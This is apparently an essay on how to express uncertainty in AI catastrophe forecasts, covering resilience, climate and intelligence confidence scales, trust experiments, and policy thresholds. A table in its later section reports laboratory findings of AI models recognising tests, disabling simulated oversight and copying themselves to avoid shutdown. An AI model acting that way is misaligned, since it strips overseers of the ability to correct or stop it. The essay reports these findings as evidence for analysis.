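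Surveys, which don't pay for accuracy, could still ask each person for a lowest figure, a highest figure and, if they have one, a best guess. Lyon (2017) combines ranges with best guesses in a single model and reports evidence that this can make a group's combined estimate more accurate. The answers would also show whether a panel's overall range of 1% to 20% comes from people who each find that whole range plausible, or from some who are sure of 1% and others who are sure of 20%. A minister or company with no reason to trust one side more may adopt the panel's whole range as its own belief. The report should then name whoever adopted the range, because it represents their belief.

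## Grades of evidence behind an estimate

Forecasters can show that an estimate has little evidence behind it by giving a range of probabilities, or by giving a single number and reporting separately how much evidence supports it. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have tried the second approach for years, with mixed results.

### Weight and resilience

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a statement from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called the weight of the argument. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way it increases the weight. Keynes admitted he was unsure how much weight mattered.

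The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an early account of a related idea, resilience, in 1977. The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* defines a credence as more resilient the less its holder expects new evidence to change it.

The beta distribution puts numbers on this. Beta(a, b) describes someone who has, in effect, seen a harmful events and b harmless ones. The chance of harm next time is a/(a + b), and one more harmful event raises it to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). The two engineers who both gave a pump a 10% chance of failing held these two beliefs:

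| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate now | 10% | 10% |
| After one harmful event | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| After one harmless event | 9.1% | 9.99% |
| Average size of the change | 1.6 points | 0.02 points |
| Middle 80% of the distribution | 1.2% to 22.6% | 8.8% to 11.2% |

Weight and resilience usually rise together, but not always. Suppose the second engineer learns that 900 of the 1,000 recorded days came from a different pump. The engineer now knows more, but the estimate is easier to move because only 100 days support it. A credence can also be very resilient without much evidence, as a dogmatist's is, so anyone who reports resilience should give a reason for it.

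There is no series of trials for an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster has to specify which new evidence they have in mind. Four months of argument hardly changed the estimates of participants in the 2022 tournament, so those estimates look resilient to discussion, but that doesn't mean the participants had much evidence. Carlsmith's reasoning was unusually detailed, yet his estimate rose from 5% to more than 10% in about a year.

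### One number with its resilience

Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that someone whose best guess is 37% shouldn't soften it to "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely". They should say 37% and add how far they expect the figure to move. They can do this by giving an interval or a standard error, or by comparing the guess with a better one, as in "12%, but if I worked on this for five more hours I'd expect to move by 6 points" or "12%, but the superforecasters' median could be anywhere from 0% to 45%".

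Lewis objects to rounding mainly because it loses information, which makes any later calculation less accurate. Rounding a 12% famine risk to 10%, for example, makes the estimated benefit of prevention a sixth too low. Listeners also can't learn from a rounded figure how unsure the speaker is, since "roughly 10%" may or may not rule out 30%.

In the tests Lewis cites, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points did not detectably worsen ordinary forecasters' scores, so a critic could say that most people's extra digits are noise. Lewis answers that a small loss is hard to detect, and that someone who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still adjust in the right direction on average. A critic could also say that the gain from not rounding is too small to matter. Lewis answers that if a decision depends on whether the risk is 10% or 12%, the estimate deserves more work, and if no more work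 is possible, the unrounded figure is still the better guide.

One reader of the essay objected that someone in a pub who hears "12.4%" will take the speaker for an expert, even if the speaker knows nothing about Sudan. Lewis replied that people will anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the more accurate one, but accepted that rounding is sometimes better for a particular listener. Neither had data on this. Another reader pointed out that a statement of resilience is itself a forecast, and that making one well may be a separate skill. Lewis is content with a rough figure for resilience, which forecasters can check by doing the five hours of work and seeing how much their estimate changes.

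Supporters of imprecise probabilities object to giving an exact number, and ask why it isn't one point higher. Lewis's proposal won't satisfy them, because it assumes that a best guess exists. But some published ranges may be closer to Lewis's view than to theirs. One commenter uses "30% to 50%" to mean an 80% interval for the credence they would reach after more thought, which is compatible with holding an exact credence now.

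The most practical objection is that a careless model builder can copy the 12% and leave out the note about resilience, whereas a range makes the uncertainty harder to leave out. That seems a good reason to print a range as well when journalists will quote the figure.

AI risk adds two more difficulties. Comparing a guess with a better estimator's works only if people agree on who the better estimator is, and many concerned experts already know the superforecasters' median and reject it. Percentage points are also a poor unit for small risks. Evidence can move a credence of p by at most 2p(1 − p) on average, and it reaches that limit when it settles the question. The limit is 21 points for a credence of 12%, but 0.76 points for the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. Forecasters with estimates that low would tell readers more by saying they could be wrong by a factor of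 ten.

### What depth is worth

The depth of evidence behind an estimate has a monetary value when someone can pay for research before deciding. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 and preventing it costs 15. At a 10% risk the expected loss is 10, so doing nothing is better. Now suppose the 10% is the average of two equally likely risks, 0.1% and 19.9%, and a study would reveal which is correct.

1. If the study finds 0.1%, the decision-maker does nothing and expects to lose 0.1.
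2. If it finds 19.9%, the decision-maker pays 15 for prevention instead of expecting to lose 19.9.
3. The average cost with the study is (0.1 + 15) / 2 = 7.55. Without it, the cost is 10.

The study is therefore worth up to 2.45. If nothing could move the 10%, a study would change no decision and would be worth nothing. In general,

value of a study = min(pL, C) − average of min(qL, C),

where L is the loss, C the cost of prevention, p the estimate now and q the estimate after the study.

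By the same formula, if the two engineers faced these costs, one more free day of observation would be worth 0.32 to the engineer with Beta(1, 9), because a failure would raise that engineer's estimate above 15% and make prevention worthwhile. The extra day would be worth nothing to the other engineer.

A study also has to be reliable enough to change the decision. If it gives the right answer only 75% of the time, an alarming result raises the estimate to 0.75 × 19.9% + 0.25 × 0.1% = 14.95%. This is just below the 15% at which prevention becomes worthwhile, so the study is worth nothing. At 80% reliability, it is worth 0.47. The value of a study also depends on the cost of prevention. The perfect study would be worth 4.95 if prevention cost 10, and nothing if it cost 20.

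Thin evidence alone therefore doesn't justify more research. Someone also has to find a study that could change the estimate by enough, and in time, to matter. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the best question anyone found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two camps. Lewis stated a related rule in the title of a 2022 essay, *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*.

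### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for confidence and probability. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017), an online copy of rules from 2010, bases confidence on evidence and agreement.

1. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
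2. They rate agreement as low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, and Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which borrows the system, describes the boundaries as "fuzzy".
4. If they can quantify the finding, they add a likelihood term with a fixed range. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. They normally do this only when confidence is high or very high.

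The panel's previous assessment also attached numbers to its confidence terms. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made confidence look like a second likelihood scale. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) records that the panel kept the terms but removed the numbers.

The AI Impacts survey's median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. In the IPCC's language, this would probably become "AI advances could cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (limited evidence, low agreement)." The 5% would be left out because confidence is too low for a likelihood term. That protects readers from false precision, but someone deciding whether to buy a safeguard would have no probability to multiply by the loss.

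### Two sentences in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, the *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It allows them to state a probability even when the evidence is weak.

1. Analysts describe the quality and credibility of their sources.
2. They state how likely the event is, using one of seven bands.
3. If they give a confidence level, they put it in a different sentence. Confidence may reflect the logic of the judgment, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well they understand the topic.
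4. They explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which developments would change it.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% |

The scale's terms have different meanings in climate reports. The tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is "very unlikely" on this scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Many AI estimates are also below 1%, and this scale has no term for them.

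A report could state the AI Impacts figure this way: "AI advances are very unlikely to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. We have low confidence in this judgment, because no comparable event has occurred, most researchers did not reply to the survey, and those who did disagreed widely." A median of exactly 5% could equally be called "almost no chance", because it is on the boundary between two bands.

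A low estimate can reasonably come with low confidence, though some analysts would reject the pairing. The National Intelligence University (2024) gives the example of an agency that says one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then reports low confidence, and calls the combination nonsensical. By the same logic, nobody could say with low confidence that AI will almost certainly not cause extinction. The objection is sound if a lack of evidence should pull every estimate towards 50%, but it shouldn't. Most specific disasters don't happen in a given period, so a low figure can be a sensible starting point before anyone has studied the case. The engineer with Beta(1, 9), for example, has a low estimate and very little evidence for it.

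### Numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller notation, called NUSAP, in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. The name comes from its five entries, which an analyst fills in starting with the number and ending with how people produced it.

| Entry | What it holds | AI Impacts' estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numeral | The figure | 5 |
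| Unit | What the figure measures | Percent: median credence of 1,321 AI researchers in October 2023, no deadline |
| Spread | How far the values range | Middle half of answers 19 points wide, with its top between 19% and 24% |
| Assessment | An overall judgment of reliability | Low: about 15% replied, and naming a narrower cause doubled the median |
| Pedigree | Scores from 0 to 4 for how people produced the figure | Theory 1, data 1, peer acceptance 1, consensus 2 |

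The pedigree scores come from a table of descriptions. For data, experiments score 4 and educated guesses score 1. For consensus, a field in which everyone but "cranks" agrees scores 4, and one with competing schools scores 2. The scores for the AI estimate are rough, and another analyst could fairly change most of them by a point. Adding them up would be a mistake, because nothing shows that a point for theory is worth the same as a point for data.

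NUSAP is the only one of these systems that keeps the number, the disagreement and the quality of the evidence together, but the result is much too long for a headline.

### Do people keep the scales apart?

American intelligence agencies have apparently not handled confidence levels very well. The National Intelligence University paper, finished in 2019, traces the problem through decades of documents. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence levels without explaining them. A 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to report confidence but didn't define the levels, and agencies settled on different criteria.

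Senior officials complained that they couldn't tell what confidence meant when it appeared in the same sentence as a probability. Their complaints led to guidance in 2013 to separate the two, and ICD 203 made this a rule in 2015. The confusion continued, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. One reason is that the same facts affect both judgments. For example, a warning of invasion from a trustworthy source raises both the estimated probability of an invasion and the analyst's confidence in that estimate. This evidence comes from documents and complaints, so it can't show how often readers misunderstand.

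Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues, in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people who had written for the climate panel. Experts gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when "medium confidence" accompanied it than when "high confidence" did. Under the panel's rules the range should stay the same, so even some authors mix the scales. (Their instinct is reasonable. Weak evidence often does justify a wider range.)

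Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser got more encouraging results in experiments they published in 2018. They split confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions range, and how much new information could change the estimate. Each part affected national security professionals' views of a decision differently, and inexperienced forecasters could also tell the three apart. The word "confidence", which covers too much, may give people more trouble than the difference between confidence and probability.

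### What could ground a grade for AI risk?

A grade needs a basis other than the grader's opinion of AI. One possible basis is forecasters' past accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored all the participants on them.

Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Even the median forecast, which was more accurate than most individuals, did no better than extending the trend. The questions suited these rules,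 since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, so it is tempting to conclude that experts deserve the higher grade. On green technology, however, their errors were larger than the superforecasters':

| Result in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
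| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts in both AI and green technology expected more progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. The experts were right about AI but wrong about green technology, so their better scores on AI may partly reflect general optimism about their own subjects.

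Accuracy also had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so it isn't yet a reason to grade either camp's estimates above the other's. A correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people, as is one below about 0.22 with the 80 experts alone. There could still be a weak correlation, especially since 38 questions measure skill only roughly. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

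Grading each step of the argument may be better, because the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the steps towards a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

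| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| AI recognises when someone is testing it | Outside evaluators and developers have both seen it in leading models |
| AI undermines oversight | Models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories, in fairly simple ways |
| AI copies itself to avoid shutdown | A model copied what it took to be its own code in at least one laboratory study, but models could not reliably complete key steps |
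| AI carries out long plans on its own | Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, though the length they could manage was growing fast |
| These abilities combine into a loss of control | Not enough evidence to determine whether or how |

A grade for the whole risk can't be much better than the grade for the last row. But the grades for the upper rows can improve quickly, and a single grade of "low confidence" for AI risk would hide that. The upper rows' grades can also go out of date within months.

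### How the international assessments word it

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence in prose, writing that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, have "robust empirical evidence", while others rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also discuss gaps in the evidence in each of the report's sections on a risk. They call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

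On loss of control, the report says that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough, given their severity, to deserve attention. "Some" could mean 5% of experts or 95%. The report is more helpful on the reasons for the dispute, which it traces to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. A label such as "low agreement" or "low confidence" would leave out those reasons.

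The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from a panel whose mandate includes documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel's members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings. The report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which would be true whether the probability were 0.1% or 90%. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, so the panel still has time to adopt a scale.

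Research on employment shows what a scale with written reasons could add. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. It takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Bengio and colleagues report no relation between AI and overall employment in either country, but falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed jobs. Their account suggests that the difference may be due more to age than to country. Both reports are careful, but someone who read only one would come away with an explanation that the other puts in doubt. If the UN panel had rated the agreement behind its explanation and listed the studies for and against it, it would have found it hard to leave out the American figures for all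 workers.

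## How readers and governments use a range

Officials and journalists often leave out ranges because they expect readers to lose trust in the figure or in the people who produced it. Psychologists have tested whether ranges reduce trust, mostly with figures on unemployment, climate and disease. Their results offer some guidance on AI risk, but AI risk estimates rest on less evidence and are more disputed.

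### What a range costs in trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest test. In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement of uncertainty. The difference between the first two averages is too small to distinguish from chance.

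The table pools four experiments with a total of 4,249 people. It gives each effect in standard deviations of individual answers, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Compared with the estimate alone | Numerical range | Sentence saying the figure is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

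An experiment outside the laboratory had a similar result. In October 2019, BBC News showed readers of a live article one of three versions of the unemployment rate, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly more uncertain but trusted it no less.

The format of a range affected readers much more than its width. In the third experiment, reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not detectably lower trust in the number. Writing the same range as "±99,000", or giving the two ends without the 116,000, lowered trust by about half a point. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people found the number about equally uncertain. A reader may therefore not notice that "0.1% to 20%" is extraordinarily wide unless the writer points it out.

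AI risk estimates are about the future, and people might judge forecasts differently from other statistics. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, either with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range didn't reduce trust in the forecast or in the forecasters. A larger study by the same group, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, found that trust in the number fell by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Both results are reassuring about short-term forecasts from epidemiological models, but AI risk estimates can extend to 2100.

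An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of those studies individually showed no effect.

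The effect on trust also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among scientists had a negative effect of 0.12. A range of AI estimates mostly reflects disagreement, so it may reduce trust slightly more than a range around an unemployment rate would. That small loss is worth accepting to let readers know that the experts disagree.

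None of these experiments used AI forecasts. The Harvard survey did ask about AI risk, but it measured the effect of a public event rather than of a range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who answered both before and after, 60% of those with little prior familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. The survey had no comparison group, and one of its two authors co-wrote the book the event was about. Still, it suggests that newcomers' estimates change easily, so the first figure they read could have a large influence.

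### Words need numbers beside them

Verbal terms avoid false precision, but readers often take them to mean something other than what the writer intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read 13 sentences based on a climate report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. The panel uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10%. The median reader took it to mean 33%, even though about half of these readers could click to open the panel's table of definitions. When a numerical range appeared beside each term, the median fell to 17%. Across the terms, the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions fell from 53% to 41%.

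Some of this confusion may come from how the sentences were worded. The researchers had introduced a double negative into one of them, which called it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that found the same pull towards 50% in every sample. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of readers understood the terms as the IPCC intended, or 40% when numbers were added.

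For AI risk, this means cautious wording can exaggerate the danger. A reader told that extinction is "very unlikely" may think the probability is closer to one in three than to the survey median of one in twenty. "Low risk" can also mislead. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, another review, reports that students and doctors take "low risk" to mean about 5% to 10%, while one official scale for medical risks calls anything above 1% high.

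Budescu recommends printing a range with every probability term and redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. Printing ranges would help with AI estimates, but redefining the terms can't do much for a risk of 0.38%, because ordinary language has no agreed phrase for it.

### The ends, the middle and the preferred figure

Suppose a newspaper reports a risk of "1% to 20%". According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, readers often assume that every value in a range is equally likely. For them, the natural summary would be the midpoint, 10.5%. Others may settle on 20%. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* cites work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which people considered the upper limit the most reliable estimate, and saw a risk as greater when given a range instead of a single figure.

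Once the outcome is known, readers also tend to call a forecast correct if the outcome is inside the range and wrong if it is just outside, whatever level of confidence the forecaster gave. A good forecaster who publishes 50% ranges will therefore seem to be wrong half the time.

A range can also let people pick the figure they prefer. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's worldviews influenced which values in an ambiguous range they thought likely. Skill with numbers didn't explain the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. For a divided panel, the correct interpretation might be "half the experts said about 0.1% and half said about 20%", which gives little support for believing 10%.

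The evidence is mixed on whether prior beliefs also change how a range affects trust. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) conclude that the effect of communicating uncertainty does depend on whether the evidence is consistent with people's beliefs (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*).

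### Manski's complaint about certainty

Governments often prefer exact figures, and analysts supply them. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise predictions based on assumptions that few people would believe if they saw them. He often cites the US Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 prediction that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and objects that no single figure could be justified for such a complicated law. He also describes "duelling certitudes", in which rival analysts make different assumptions and publish exact, contradictory answers.

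Manski's remedy is to work out first what the data imply without assumptions, and then show how each assumption narrows the answer. A good test is to estimate what share of all the researchers contacted for the 2023 AI Impacts survey would have given extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. About 15% of them took part, and 51% of the participants asked about losing control of AI gave that answer.

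| Assumption about those who didn't take part | Share of all researchers contacted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8% to 93% |
| Between 25% and 51% of them would agree | 29% to 51% |
| They think just like those who did | 51% |

The 8% assumes that no non-participant would agree (0.15 × 51%), and the 93% assumes that all of them would, which adds 85 percentage points. A range of 8% to 93% is too wide to be much use to a minister, but the first row shows that the figure of "half of AI researchers" depends almost entirely on the assumption in the last row. Manski's general point is that stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers.

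Manski also retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A single number is easier to remember and to compare with other risks, and it can go straight into a Brier score, which a set of probabilities can't. It may also spread further. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that expressing uncertainty makes science posts spread less. These are good reasons to print a number but weaker reasons to omit the range, because the trust experiments suggest that putting a range after the number reduces trust very little.

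### When the summary leaves out the reasons

Readers can't learn what a forecast means from a range alone, even a good one. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog summary, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

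Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the blog had left out an important passage of the full report.

| | Blog summary | Full report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 2028, 2030 and 2033 | The same finding |
| What beating the benchmark would mean | Its significance "is debated" | Forecasters disagree, and the report explains why |
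| Types of question | Not mentioned | AI does well on weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitics |
| Design of the test | Not mentioned | A fixed human score from 2024, many data-heavy questions and repeated attempts by AI may overstate its skill |

The complaint is fair about the reasons, because a superforecaster could expect AI to pass the test early if the test favours AI, and "bullish" suggests a different reason. But the forecast date was still early, and the blog included a warning that people disputed the milestone's significance. As with the press release for the Delphi study, the useful cautions were in the document that fewer people would read, and quartiles around 2028 wouldn't have supplied them.

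Good Judgment has a stake in the result, and its summary also needs careful reading. Good Judgment says that superforecasters are "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on questions taken from markets, where the superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). The AI's score is 48% higher than the superforecasters', but if the AI's score is the baseline, the difference is only 32%.

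### The case for giving governments no number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such probabilities altogether, even when they are reported as a range. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster has only three ways to provide those reasons.

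1. **Past cases.** An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can count similar cases for extinction by AI, and the substitutes people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, tell us little about whether humans would lose control of AI.
2. **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the frequency of giant asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technology and governance, for which there is no comparable model.
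3. **Judgment.** Without cases or theory, forecasters have to guess. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. For superforecasters it ran from almost zero to 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scores can't detect forecasters who overestimate rare events, so a good record may not be enough to justify trusting their guesses. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports it exactly, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%.

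With a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance that F comes out ahead. With the Brier score it would take about a trillion. The Brier figure follows in three steps:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are one event in a hundred.
2. G's error on those is tiny. Averaged over all events, it worsens G's score by 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003.
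3. Luck moves an average score over N events by about √(0.1/N). For luck to shrink to the size of G's error, N has to be nearly a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the setup makes the test much harder than necessary. If F and G predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 events would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, because around five would happen while G's forecasts would imply at least ten. A test can therefore detect overestimates when there are many rare events to predict. There is no such series for extinction, so the conclusion about AI still holds, even though the test needs far fewer than a hundred million events.

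Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting about it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, which encourages uncertain forecasters to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show which way the estimates are biased.

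Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider predictions about AI milestones and economic effects useful for policy because these predictions can build a track record. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they still objected to probabilities of catastrophe and recommended policies that make society more resilient across many possible futures.

### What refusing a number leaves in place

The philosopher Huw Price makes the most important opposing argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), though he doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to use rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that rejects a $4 million safeguard against a $100 million loss acts as if the risk were below 4%, even if nobody writes that estimate down. Writing it down at least lets others challenge it.

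The reply shows that declining to state an estimate isn't neutral, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. An estimate of 4% is no more justified when it is left unstated. The government's decision to reject the safeguard also implies only a ceiling on the risk, and the government might have had other reasons, such as the safeguard's effect on people's rights.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of catastrophe would do so much harm that anyone who dismisses it must be extremely sure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes any probability, however small, decisive. Price answers that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answer relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

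Economists have tried to avoid the dispute over the exact probability by asking how much depends on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In the model, even a low risk justifies large spending on safety. If the risk can't be removed, the planner may prefer not to build the most powerful AI, unless the benefits of growth have no upper limit. The planner needs some reason to think the risk isn't negligible, but doesn't need to choose between 1% and 5%.

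One reader of the 2024 essay also objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that work across a range of estimates, but describe them as policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader reasonably asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

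Another reader argued that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a probability of doom. If engineers are certain to deflect an asteroid, it poses almost no risk, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. With AI, it is harder to say what "no precautions" would mean, because companies already try to make their products controllable. This seems a better objection to the headline number than the lack of past cases, and reporting a range doesn't address it either.

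### A range that crosses a threshold

British safety regulators have traditionally treated a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. The same yearly risk of extinction by AI, from the 2022 tournament until 2100, would add up to 1 − 0.9999^78, or about 0.8%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below this limit and the AI experts' 3% is above it.

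The middle half of each group's answers crosses the limit. A regulator who compares the lower quartiles with it will find the risk tolerable according to both groups. One who compares the upper quartiles will find it intolerable according to both. (The real yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, which makes the comparison rougher still.)

A stricter limit could remove the ambiguity. As a crude ceiling for AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. That rate is per flight, but if a regulator adopted one in 10 million as a yearly limit, the total risk allowed by 2100 would be about 0.0008%. The middle half of the experts' answers is far above that, so the risk would exceed the limit whether the estimate was 0.25% or 12%.

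Even when a range crosses the official limit, the best action may be the same at every point in it. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI disaster is between 0.002% and 0.05%, the tolerable limit is 0.01%, and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is then between $20 million and $500 million a year.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Expected yearly benefit | Worth it? |
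| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | $5 million | 50% | $10 million to $250 million | Yes, throughout the range |
| Extensive testing | $50 million | 80% | $16 million to $400 million | Only if the risk is above 0.00625% |
| Halting use | $2 billion | 100% | $20 million to $500 million | No, throughout the range |

The range matters only for testing, where the break-even point is inside it:

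break-even risk = cost / (loss × share of risk removed).

That point differs from the official limit. At a risk of 0.008%, the hazard is officially tolerable, but the tests are still worth buying. Decision rules for sets of probabilities can give different answers about whether to buy the tests, and a study that narrows the range could be worth paying for. A narrower range wouldn't change the decision about the other two measures.

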